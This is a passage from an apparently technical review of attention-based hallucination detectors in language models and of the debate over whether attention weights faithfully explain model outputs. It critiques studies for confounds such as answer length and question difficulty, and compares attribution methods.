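*MAGIC* attributes its improvement over using the whole attention matrix to separating text from image. But the whole matrix includes a row for every prompt token, and those rows are the same whatever the model answers. With 300 prompt tokens and a 10-token answer, only 10 of the 310 rows belong to the answer. Much of the improvement could come from dropping the prompt rows. Computing a single coefficient over the answer's rows, without separating text from image, would show how much.

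Concentration also has little advantage over attention shares. In all six settings, the best competing detector scored within about 0.015 of *MAGIC*, and on PathVQA with LLaVA-Med it scored higher (0.870 against 0.857). In five of the six, that competitor was an adaptation of Lookback Lens. *MAGIC* puts the weights from all steps of an answer into one list, which mixes share with concentration, so the two kinds of detector may use much of the same information.

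To explain the results, *MAGIC* lists the five heads of each kind whose Gini coefficients differ most significantly between hallucinated and other answers. A positive difference means the coefficient is higher for hallucinated answers. Cohen's $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

| Model | Attention to | Difference in Gini coefficient | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
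| MedGemma | Question | +0.035 to +0.049 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| MedGemma | Image | −0.028 to −0.017 | −0.73 to −0.56 |
| LLaVA-Med | Question | +0.0025 to +0.011 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| LLaVA-Med | Image, three heads | −0.016 to −0.012 | −0.36 to −0.34 |
| LLaVA-Med | Image, two heads | +0.008 and +0.011 | 0.27 and 0.39 |

Such small differences can still be informative if a head's coefficient varies little from answer to answer. If the values for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variance, a $d$ of 0.75 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70 for that head alone, and a $d$ of 0.27 corresponds to 0.58. The detector does better by combining many weak signals.

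*MAGIC* proposes that a hallucinating model concentrates its attention on a few words of the question and spreads it diffusely over the image. MedGemma's selected heads fit this description, but two of LLaVA-Med's five image heads show the opposite pattern, with more concentrated attention during hallucination. Answer length could also explain the result for the question heads, since putting all steps in one list can raise the Gini coefficient for long answers. The same effect would tend to raise the image coefficients too, so it doesn't explain why MedGemma's are lower. *MAGIC* reports no control for answer length.

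### Entropy and mistakes in maths

*Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (More and Pawar, 2026) uses a few summary figures for each answer instead of one figure per head. It compares a classifier based on attention entropy with one based on the model's output probabilities, using two small Qwen2.5 models.

| Problems | Model size (parameters) | AUROC, output features | AUROC, attention features | Gain |
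|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.5 billion | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 1.5 billion | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| MATH-500 | 3 billion | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

In More and Pawar's results, the AUROC for attention falls from 0.699 to 0.658, which is evidence against their tentative suggestion that attention becomes more informative in larger models and on harder problems. The gain from attention grows only because the output features get worse faster.

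The last row is based on 254 answers, so an AUROC near 0.66 has a standard error of about 0.03 even if right and wrong answers are evenly balanced. The reported 95% interval for the gain, 0.057 to 0.095, comes from repeatedly splitting the same answers, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

Despite its name, the study's main new measure, "temporal attention dispersion", captures how much attention entropy varies across layers, not over time. At each step, More and Pawar average the entropy of the heads in each layer and take the standard deviation across layers. They then average these standard deviations over the answer. If the four layers of a small model have entropies of 3, 1, 1 and 3 nats at every step, the dispersion is 1 nat, even though no layer's entropy changes. If all four layers jump together from 1 nat to 3 nats between steps, the dispersion is 0.

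In the 3-billion-parameter model's classifier, the coefficients link a high maximum attention entropy in an answer to failure and a high average to success. More and Pawar interpret this as a sign of sudden losses of focus. But entropy also tends to rise as the text grows, and they don't divide it by its largest possible value. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over a 150-token prompt and everything written since. Its highest entropy exceeds its average by 0.36 nats in a 200-token answer and by 0.65 nats in an 800-token answer. A classifier that adds the maximum and subtracts the average could therefore be detecting long answers.

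### HeadEntropy

A classifier that uses hundreds of heads can find some pattern in almost any dataset if there is no prediction about which way each head should differ between right and wrong answers. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* avoids this by deriving the direction from a theory. Its measure, HeadEntropy, is based on $1 - \sum w_i^2$, the Gini–Simpson index of a head's attention weights.

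This quantity also measures how sensitive attention weights are to small changes in the scores. If the score of token $i$ rises slightly, its weight changes at the rate $w_i(1-w_i)$. Summing over all tokens gives $\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 = 1 - \sum w_i^2$. The sum is near 1 for a head that spreads its attention widely and 0 for a head with all its weight on one token, where a small change in the scores hardly affects the weights.

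According to the theory, training stabilizes the attention patterns behind what a model has learned, so attention that shifts easily suggests an answer with less support from the training data. A test on successive training checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model found some evidence for this. The measure fell further on trivia questions whose answers the model had just learned than on others, though the change was tiny (about 0.0035).

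The main experiments covered five models and five datasets. A classifier trained and tested on the same dataset had an average AUROC of 0.867, which fell to about 0.74 on datasets it hadn't trained on. Averaging the measure over all heads, without any training, gave 0.736, so the classifier's advantage over the plain average didn't carry over to new datasets.

The plain average worked well in the three Qwen3 models (0.80 to 0.82) and moderately in Gemma-4-12B (0.733), but it was close to chance in Llama-3.1-8B (0.536). The paper does not explain this difference. Output length is one possible explanation, because the Qwen3 and Gemma models wrote reasoning traces and Llama did not. Outputs were limited to 768 tokens, and the researchers removed cut-off answers from the training data but not from the test data. An output that stops before its final answer counts as wrong, so a measure that rises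 with length would score better because cut-off outputs are long.

HeadEntropy can rise with length. In the earlier example of attention fading, where one token scores 5 points above all the others, $1 - \sum w_i^2$ rises from 0.64 with 100 tokens to 0.98 with 1,000. On a set of multiple-choice medical questions, Qwen3-8B's traces averaged 505 tokens. It got 39% right and Llama got 50%, although Qwen3-8B beat Llama on two other datasets. Either many cut-off answers or weaker medical knowledge could explain its lower score on the medical questions.

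The same experiments included the lookback ratio averaged over all heads. A high ratio should indicate a right answer. It did on trivia questions (0.719), but on maths problems it indicated a wrong one (0.376). Length could also produce this reversal. If a 100-token prompt always gets 60% of the attention, much of it through an attention sink, the lookback ratio is 0.60 after 100 generated tokens and 0.88 after 500. Wrong answers would then have higher ratios if they were longer than right ones.

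Attention statistics averaged over heads have also predicted answer quality poorly. *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared attention entropy with GPT-4's grades for open-ended answers from two 7-billion-parameter models. The average correlations were 0.12 to 0.13, while those for a measure based on output probabilities were 0.60 to 0.61.

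### Answer length

A longer answer has more room for mistakes. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of containing an error, 23% of five-sentence answers and 64% of twenty-sentence answers will have at least one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 0.27 for the shortest fifth of answers and 0.85 for the longest fifth on one dataset where answer length varies widely.

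Length alone therefore predicts wrong answers fairly well. On short factual questions in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), length had an average AUROC of 0.67 for a Llama model and 0.69 for a Mistral model. Two detectors based on internal representations correlated with length at 0.76 to 0.89. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on chest X-rays, and the AUROC for length ranged from 0.71 to 0.91 across individual models. *MAGIC*'s results of 0.69 to 0.89 fall in much the same range. The datasets differ, so this overlap doesn't show that *MAGIC* detects length, but its results need a comparison with length.

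The most direct way to control for answer length is to train one classifier on length alone and another on length plus the attention statistics. The difference between their AUROCs is what attention adds. Another way is to compare only answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a different kind of detector, whose AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four length groups. It was 0.865 among the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 answers.

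A good detector gives higher scores to wrong answers, which are often longer, so a correlation between its score and length doesn't by itself discredit it. *The First Token Knows* (2026) accounts for this by removing the effect of correctness from both score and length before computing the correlation. For a confidence score in a Llama model, this changed the correlation from −0.16 to −0.02 on one set of trivia questions, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another, where the score still depended on length.

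### Question type and difficulty

A detector can also score well by recognising hard questions rather than wrong answers. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 10% wrong answers, and half are hard, with 90% wrong answers. A statistic that only distinguishes hard questions from easy ones has an AUROC of 0.90 overall, but within either group it predicts wrong answers no better than chance.

This matters for medical datasets such as PathVQA, which mix yes/no questions with open-ended ones. Part of the apparent effect of length in Wang and Li's data came from such a mixture. Length had an AUROC of 0.782 across all models and questions, but the AUROC was 0.789 for diagnosis requests, 0.645 for open-ended descriptions and 0.449 for yes/no questions. Splitting the X-rays by number of medical findings made little difference (0.765 to 0.798), so question type mattered more than this measure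 of difficulty.

Reporting the AUROC for each type of question only partly controls for difficulty, because questions of the same type still vary. A stricter control is to have the model answer each question many times with some randomness, then compare right and wrong answers to the same question. A detector that only recognises hard questions would then have an AUROC of 0.5, because the prompt is identical. Another check, which takes less compute, is to measure the attention statistics before the model writes its first word. If they predict errors as well as statistics measured after the answer, the detector is probably picking up difficulty. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* notes that other researchers have predicted correctness from hidden states before the first word is written.

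### Heads selected after the fact

Choosing the heads with the smallest p-values exaggerates how much they differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads that vary independently and carry no information about errors. In a comparison of 225 right and 225 wrong answers, the five most extreme heads would still have a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.3, positive or negative. With 2,500 answers of each kind, their $d$ would be just under 0.1. LLaVA-Med's image heads in *MAGIC* have values of 0.27 to 0.39, so whether they exceed what chance would produce depends on the number of answers compared.

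This problem affects the explanation more than the detector. *MAGIC*'s classifier uses every head it measures, not just the selected ones, and its AUROC is measured on separate test questions. But the account of what hallucination looks like is based on the selected heads. To check it, researchers could use half of the answers to choose the heads and predict the direction of each difference, then measure the differences on the other half. Repeating the selection with randomly shuffled labels would show how large the differences get by chance.

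### Detectors on new models

A detector that works on only one model may depend on quirks of that model. Chuang and colleagues also tested Lookback Lens on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 1,600 attention heads, compared with 1,024 in the smaller model. They ran both models on the same texts and fitted a linear map from the larger model's ratios to the smaller model's. On questions with marked passages, the transferred detector had an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.933 for one trained on the larger model.

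Detectors are much harder to transfer between less closely related models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, training detectors on five and testing them on the sixth, with each model held out in turn. The table shows average AUROCs for spotting hallucinated tokens in three tasks.

| Detector | AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, heads matched by position | 0.515 |
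| Lookback ratios, heads aligned first | 0.571 |
| Output probabilities | 0.598 |
| LEMON, attention only | 0.656 |
| LEMON, attention and output probabilities | 0.694 |

LEMON is a neural network that treats the heads within a layer as interchangeable, so its result doesn't depend on how they are numbered. A version without this property reached only 0.587. Because LEMON treats heads as interchangeable, its success doesn't show that any particular head is the source of errors.

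Even a simple entropy threshold may not work across models. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each. Average attention entropy ranged from 1.81 nats in a Llama model to 2.40 in a Gemma model. A cut-off of 2.1 nats would therefore classify a typical Gemma step as unfocused and a typical Llama step as focused, whether or not the answers were right.

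Testing a detector on unseen models, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues do, is the right control for quirks of individual models, but it doesn't remove influences that all the models share. For example, hallucinated answers were longer on average in every model that Wang and Li tested, so a detector that only picked out long answers would transfer well to unseen models.

### Detection without a diagnosis

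A detector can be useful without identifying the cause of an error. Wang and Li's best length threshold, 745 characters, caught 68.7% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the others. A hospital could use such a threshold to choose which answers a radiologist should check.

Attention-based detectors can also improve a model's output. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat repeatedly generate eight possible eight-token continuations and kept the one with the highest Lookback Lens score for accuracy. The share of accurate news summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. With detectors based on hidden states, the share was between 47.5% and 48.9%, so the gain didn't come just from having eight options. Monitoring with LEMON adds only 6% to 8% to the time Llama-2-13B takes to generate text.

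Neither result came from changing the model's attention. Lookback Lens chose between texts the model had already written, so its success shows that lookback ratios help predict accuracy. To show that low attention to a document causes hallucinations, researchers would have to change that attention while holding the question and the preceding text fixed, and check whether the hallucinations change.

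## The dispute over attention as explanation

A detector can predict errors without showing what caused them. But when a heat map colours the most attended words of a prompt, readers take those words to be the reason for the output, which is a stronger claim. In 2019 and 2020, researchers argued over whether attention weights can support that claim. They mostly tested small text classifiers, so only part of the argument applies to today's language models.

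### Faithfulness and plausibility

In this dispute, an explanation is a set of scores, one for each input token, meant to show how much each token contributed to a particular output. An explanation is faithful if its scores reflect what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

Suppose a classifier has learned to label film reviews negative whenever they name a certain director. One review names the director and also calls the film a "waste". The classifier relies on the name, so a faithful heat map highlights it, although a reader might then think the method had failed. Highlighting "waste" instead would be plausible but unfaithful. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also count an accurate account of a wrong decision as faithful.

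Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) first defines a faithful measure as one that represents the true reasoning behind a decision. To make this more precise, it then describes faithful attention as attention to the words a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to plausibility. The heat map with the director's name would not count as faithful under this second definition.

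### Jain and Wallace's two premises

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights are faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different output. Jain and Wallace found that neither held consistently.

Their main models process the text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that goes through the words one by one in both directions, so each word's hidden state can depend on the whole text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted sum of the hidden states, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about short passages.

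To test the first premise, they compared attention with gradients, which estimate the output's sensitivity to each word, and with leave-one-out, which deletes a word and measures how much the output changes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the measures agree on the order of 70% of pairs.

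| Texts | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

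The last column shows results for simpler models in which each word's hidden state depends on that word alone. Attention works the same way in both kinds of model, so the low agreement probably comes from the BiLSTM, which mixes information from other words into each hidden state. A large weight on one word may therefore reflect information from elsewhere in the text.

Irrelevant words could lower τ, because their order is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace reply that this would also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than that between attention and leave-one-out. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), Neely and colleagues later objected that comparing attention with another measure assumes the other measure is nearly right, yet they found little agreement among a range of attribution methods.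 Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the truth either. A low correlation therefore shows that attention and gradients can't both rank words correctly by importance, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the output often barely changed, even when the original weights had a clear peak. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found weights with almost no overlap with the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with both. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes,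 where a few telltale words probably decide the label.

Alternative attention weights that give the same or nearly the same output are likely to exist because the final layer, in effect, gives each hidden state a score and averages the scores using the weights. If three words score 4, 0 and 2, the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give 2, although the first set puts all its weight on the first two words and the second puts it all on the third. An average film review in these tests has 179 tokens, so 179 weights determine a single number. If all the hidden states have nearly the same score, any weights give nearly the same output.

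### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights rank the importance of the hidden states entering the attention layer, not how those states relate to the original words. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible labels. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked the output.

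Removing the item with the largest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item, which supports using attention as an explanation. But the two removals often had almost the same effect, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted label in 84% to 90% of texts. Redundancy explains part of this. If several sentences each reveal that a question is about sport, the model doesn't need any particular one.

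They then removed items one after another until the label changed, reasoning that a good ranking should need few removals. Attention order usually beat random order. They also ranked items by the gradient of the winning label's probability with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, gradient order changed the label sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention order did. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits the pattern in Jain and Wallace's table.

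Gradients have an advantage in this comparison because they can be negative, which puts items that count against the predicted label at the end of the ranking. Attention weights are never negative, so in a review that praises the service but condemns the food, "good" may get a large weight even though it counts against a negative rating.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often attention misleads in this way. They removed the most attended item and checked whether the model became more confident in its original answer, which would mean that the item had been lowering that confidence. This happened in 31% of cases for restaurant and business reviews, 28% for news topics and 40% for questions about images. When they multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, the rates fell to 2%, 3% and 6%.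 Multiplying by the gradient's absolute value gave 15%, 7% and 25%, so part of the improvement came from choosing a different top item. The problem generally grew as they added layers.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations with gradients but reject Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that one model could produce all the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

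Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions with equal weights on all words. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If equal weights do just as well, experiments that change the weights can't show much about attention, so they dropped two of the six datasets.

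For the other four, they trained a complete rival model to copy the original's outputs while keeping its attention as different as possible. They also gave each model's attention weights to a simple word-level classifier, which scores every word without seeing its neighbours and uses the weights to combine the scores. The table shows F1 scores for one setting of the rival's training.

| Task | Original model | Rival model | Word-level, equal weights | Word-level, original's attention | Word-level, rival's attention |
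|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The rival models matched or nearly matched the original model's performance on three tasks, even though their attention was almost as different from the original's as possible. When their attention was required to differ less, they did so on all four tasks. A single trained model can therefore reach much the same predictions with very different attention, which supports Jain and Wallace.

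The rivals did worse only when their attention guided the word-level classifier, and not for anaemia. For single sentences and film reviews, their attention was a worse guide than equal weights. This shows that ordinary training leads attention to words that are informative about the task, even for a classifier with a different design. It does not show that those words produced the original model's output. A rival's BiLSTM might store the meaning of "waste" in the hidden state of "was" and attend to it there. The word-level classifier receives only the word "was", so it would perform poorly with that attention even though the attention correctly showed where the rival found its information.

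Tutek and Šnajder raise a different concern, that training a rival model to copy the original's outputs, including its mistakes, may lead it to rely on the same patterns in the data and therefore to have similar attention. If so, the experiment understates how far attention can differ between equally good models.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on what people want from an explanation. They consider attention still usable for plausible explanations, but caution anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation". Their reply shows that finding alternative weights for one text doesn't justify a general conclusion about attention. It doesn't apply to Serrano and Smith's removal experiments, which compare rankings of the model's own weights.

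### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone should use attention to find out which input tokens mattered when other methods exist for that purpose. These input attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, measure each token's effect along the whole path from input to output. Attention weights describe one point in the middle of that path, where the hidden states may already contain information from other tokens.

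Leave-one-out is one such method. Another multiplies the gradient by the input, because a model can be sensitive to an input that contributes nothing to the output. If the output is $3x + 2y$, with $x = 0$ and $y = 5$, the gradient is larger for $x$, but the output comes entirely from $y$. A third method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero even for an important word.

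Bastings and Filippova argue that convenience is a weak argument for using attention as an explanation, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

Their argument concerns developers who need a faithful account of a model. They allow that attention may be useful for other people and purposes, and cite an experiment in which attention trained with human guidance helped people finish a task faster. They also admit that input attribution has faults. Deleting a word can create a text unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the output. Scores for single tokens also can't show how words interact.

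### What carries over to language models

In a BiLSTM classifier, the recurrent network carries information between words, and attention only combines the results. In a standard transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention heads. Making the attention weights equal should therefore do much more damage in a transformer, as Bastings and Filippova report for machine translation. The finding that shuffling attention weights often makes little difference is unlikely to hold for a whole language model.

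The arithmetic of alternative weights also applies to language models. A head in Llama 3 8B outputs 128 numbers. Matching those numbers and making the weights sum to 1 imposes 129 conditions, so over 130 or more tokens there are always other weights that give exactly the same output. As with the classifiers, the model's queries and keys may not be able to produce those weights.

Mixed hidden states are a bigger problem in deep models. Tutek and Šnajder stress that an attention weight in a recurrent model applies to a word in its context rather than to the word alone. They propose training models to keep each hidden state close to its word, for example by adding the word's own vector to it. Transformers already do something similar, because each layer adds to a token's hidden state rather than replacing it, but by layer 30 the sum also includes the output of every earlier layer.

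The effect of changing attention is also harder to interpret in a transformer. In Jain and Wallace's models, only the final prediction came after the attention layer, so they could change the weights without affecting anything but the prediction. In a transformer, new weights in layer 5 alter the hidden states that layer 6 uses to compute its weights. An experimenter has to decide whether to let the later weights change or hold them at their old values. Grimsley and colleagues, whom Bastings and Filippova cite, argue that attention cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can change it while keeping every other variable fixed.

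Changes in the output also need to be measured differently. Serrano and Smith warn that checking for a changed label is too coarse for language modelling, where almost anything might change the next word. Current studies often measure how much less probable the original text becomes.

### Attribution methods built on attention

Explaining a language model's output with attention requires combining the distributions of its many heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows that the usual method, a plain average over layers and heads, is unreliable. In one example, when Phi-3.5-mini stated the length of a player's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances in the source text that the answer draws on, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

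Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head. The score of a passage $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s) ,$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the attention share that head $h$ gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient. Suppose one head gives two passages shares of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. A plain average ranks the second passage higher, at 0.40 against 0.35. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, the first passage wins by 0.55 to 0.16.

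To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random halves of the source text 32 times in each of 2,000 examples and measured how the probability of the generated sentence changed. They removed text by blocking attention to it in all layers and heads. On new examples, AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as a method that runs many removals for every example. It also worked when the average did poorly, as with Phi-3.5-mini, and coefficients learned on general instructions transferred to other tasks.

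This supports using attention weights as data, but not reading them directly. AT2's scores are faithful, in the sense that they predict the effect of removing passages, because removal experiments determined which heads to trust. A sum of separate scores also can't fully represent redundancy. If either of two passages is enough for the answer, removing both has a large effect even though removing just one has none.

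The method in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, called MACS, needs no training. In each layer, it takes the largest weight $m$ that any head gives to a prompt token, converts it to $0.8m + 0.2$, and multiplies the results across layers. A token with a largest weight of 0.3 in each of four layers scores $0.44^4$, or 0.037. A token with 0.9 in one layer and 0.1 in the other three has the same average but scores only 0.020. MACS therefore favours tokens that get steady attention at every depth. (It also spreads attention to generated tokens evenly over the prompt, but leaving out this step made almost no difference.)

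The table compares methods on 350 questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered from a supplied text. Attention Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, AtMan changes attention scores and measures the effect on the output, and AttnLRP starts at the output and passes relevance back through each layer.

| Method | Finding the answer in the text | Effect of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
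| Attention Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

The middle column shows how well each method ranks the tokens of the correct answer above the rest of the text, with 1 as a perfect score. It is closer to a test of plausibility, since a method scores well by highlighting the words a person would choose. It also uses the best-scoring step of each generated answer, which no one could identify without knowing the correct answer. AtMan produces only one set of scores per answer, so there is no best step to select.

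The last column shows the results of a faithfulness test, which compares how much the model's output changes when the experimenters block attention to the highest-ranked tokens with how much it changes when they block attention to the lowest-ranked ones. By this test, MACS is about as good as AttnLRP and far better than Rollout. MACS is also faster than AttnLRP. Llama generated 7.5 tokens per second without attribution, 5.7 with MACS and 3.5 with AttnLRP.

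Attention can therefore support fairly faithful attributions in a current type of model, if the method combines layers and heads well. Rollout, which combines the same weights differently, does little better than chance at finding the answer.

### Gini coefficients and the word "focus"

Reporting a Gini coefficient is a weaker claim than presenting a heat map, because the coefficient measures only how unevenly attention is distributed. It remains correct even if none of the attended tokens affected the output. Shuffling the weights doesn't change it, so Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment undermines heat maps but not the coefficient.

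Saying that a model "focused" on the question suggests that it used the question, which is a stronger claim than saying its attention was concentrated there. Fu describes a model as "looking around", and More and Pawar describe sudden losses of focus. Both descriptions infer what the model was doing from how its attention was spread. That inference needs the same kind of evidence as an explanation based on a heat map.

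Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test is useful for checking claims about concentration because it removes concentration. Their news classifier did almost as well with equal weights, so the concentration of its attention can explain very little of its accuracy. They also compared rival models. Two film-review classifiers had almost the same F1 score despite very different attention, so a difference in attention statistics needn't mean a difference in performance.

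An attention share is more like a heat map than a Gini coefficient is, because it measures attention to a specific group of tokens. But "the prompt received 60% of the attention" still only describes where attention went. If we say "the model relied on the prompt", we imply that the output would have changed without the prompt, which we can test only by removing or blocking it.

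## Attention weight, contribution and causal influence

A token's attention weight, contribution and causal influence can differ widely. Its contribution is the amount it adds to the output of a head or layer, which depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Its causal influence is the difference it makes to the model's output, which also depends on what the rest of the network does with that contribution.

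### From weight to contribution

Suppose a head attends to four tokens with two-dimensional value vectors.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Length of weight × value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (0.2, 0) | (0.12, 0) | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.1 | (5, 0) | (0.50, 0) | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.2 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.40) | 0.40 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | (−1, −4) | (−0.10, −0.40) | 0.41 | −0.19 |

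The head's output is the sum of the fourth column, (0.52, 0). Token A has six times the weight of token B, but B adds about four times as much to the output.

Norm-based analysis, which Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects for this. It multiplies each attention weight by the length, or norm, of the value vector after the layer has projected it back to the size of the hidden state. The fifth column shows the result. Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that length ignores direction. The vectors for C and D are both long, but they point in nearly opposite directions and mostly cancel out.

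Their contribution weight takes direction into account. For a token $j$ with weight $\alpha_j$ and projected value vector $v_j$, and a head with output $y$, it is

$$c_j = \alpha_j \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} \cdot \cos(y, v_j) .$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative norm and the alignment, which is 1 if the value vector points the same way as the output and −1 if it points the opposite way. B's contribution is their product, 0.1 × 9.6 × 1 = 0.96. Contributions sum to 1 over the tokens, but a token's contribution can be negative if its alignment is negative, as for D.

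A second version compares each token's vector with the combined output of all heads in the layer, so the contributions sum to 1 across all heads and tokens. A head that adds little to the output then has a small total. Attention weights can't show this, because they sum to 1 in every head.

In the "Cats chase mice" example, the contributions are 0.38, 0.23 and 0.38, so the two prompt words account for 0.62 of the contribution but receive 0.91 of the attention.

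A token with a contribution of zero can still affect the head's output. C scores zero only because D's term cancels it. If C's term were removed, the output would move from (0.52, 0) to (0.52, −0.40), a distance of 0.40, which is the length in the fifth column. Norm-based analysis therefore measures how far the output would move without one token's term, while the contribution weight measures how much of the actual output points in that token's direction.

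### What attention leaves out

Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated how well each combination of factors predicts the contribution weights in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of variance each combination explains on web text.

| Factors | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5.5% | 7.9% | 44.9% |
| Attention weight × relative norm | 48.9% | 15.7% | 57.9% |
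| Attention weight × alignment | 30.5% | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| Relative norm × alignment | 2.0% | 72.5% | 2.1% |

The table shows how much information attention weights leave out. It can't show that contribution is the right measure of importance, because all three factors together would explain 100% of the variance by definition. The 5.5% figure is so low mainly because of the first token, which is an attention sink. Among the other tokens, attention explains almost half of the variance, and direction adds more than length does.

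The first token receives 70.8% of the attention in this model but accounts for only 14.2% of the contribution. The paper's table lists identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the first token receives 63.2% of the attention and accounts for 24.3% of the contribution.

Concentration also differs between contributions and attention weights, and the direction of the difference depends on whether the first token, the attention sink, is included. In the 8B model, contributions have higher entropy than attention weights with the first token included (1.79 against 1.21 nats) and lower entropy without it (2.27 against 2.61).

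### Removing the highest-ranked tokens

To test which measure best identifies important tokens, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four ways: by attention weight, by weight times norm, by weight times norm relative to the layer's output, and by the absolute size of the contribution. They then zeroed the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. If a ranking is faithful, predictions should get much worse when its top tokens are zeroed and only slightly worse when its bottom tokens are.

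They tested four measures on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using school maths problems and web text. Raw attention was the least faithful measure and contribution the most faithful. Adding direction improved faithfulness the most. Ranking tokens by contribution and removing the lowest also preserved Llama's accuracy on question-answering tests at higher removal rates than the other rankings did.

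These tests excluded attention sinks from removal. When the researchers included them, removing the most attended tokens made the models collapse immediately, while removing the tokens with the largest contributions caused a more gradual decline. By the test's own standard, high attention weights did identify critical tokens, since the models collapsed without them. The researchers nevertheless treat the result as a failure of attention, because the tokens it ranked highest have no meaning. Contribution is the better guide to which words supply content, but it can miss a token that the model needs for another reason.

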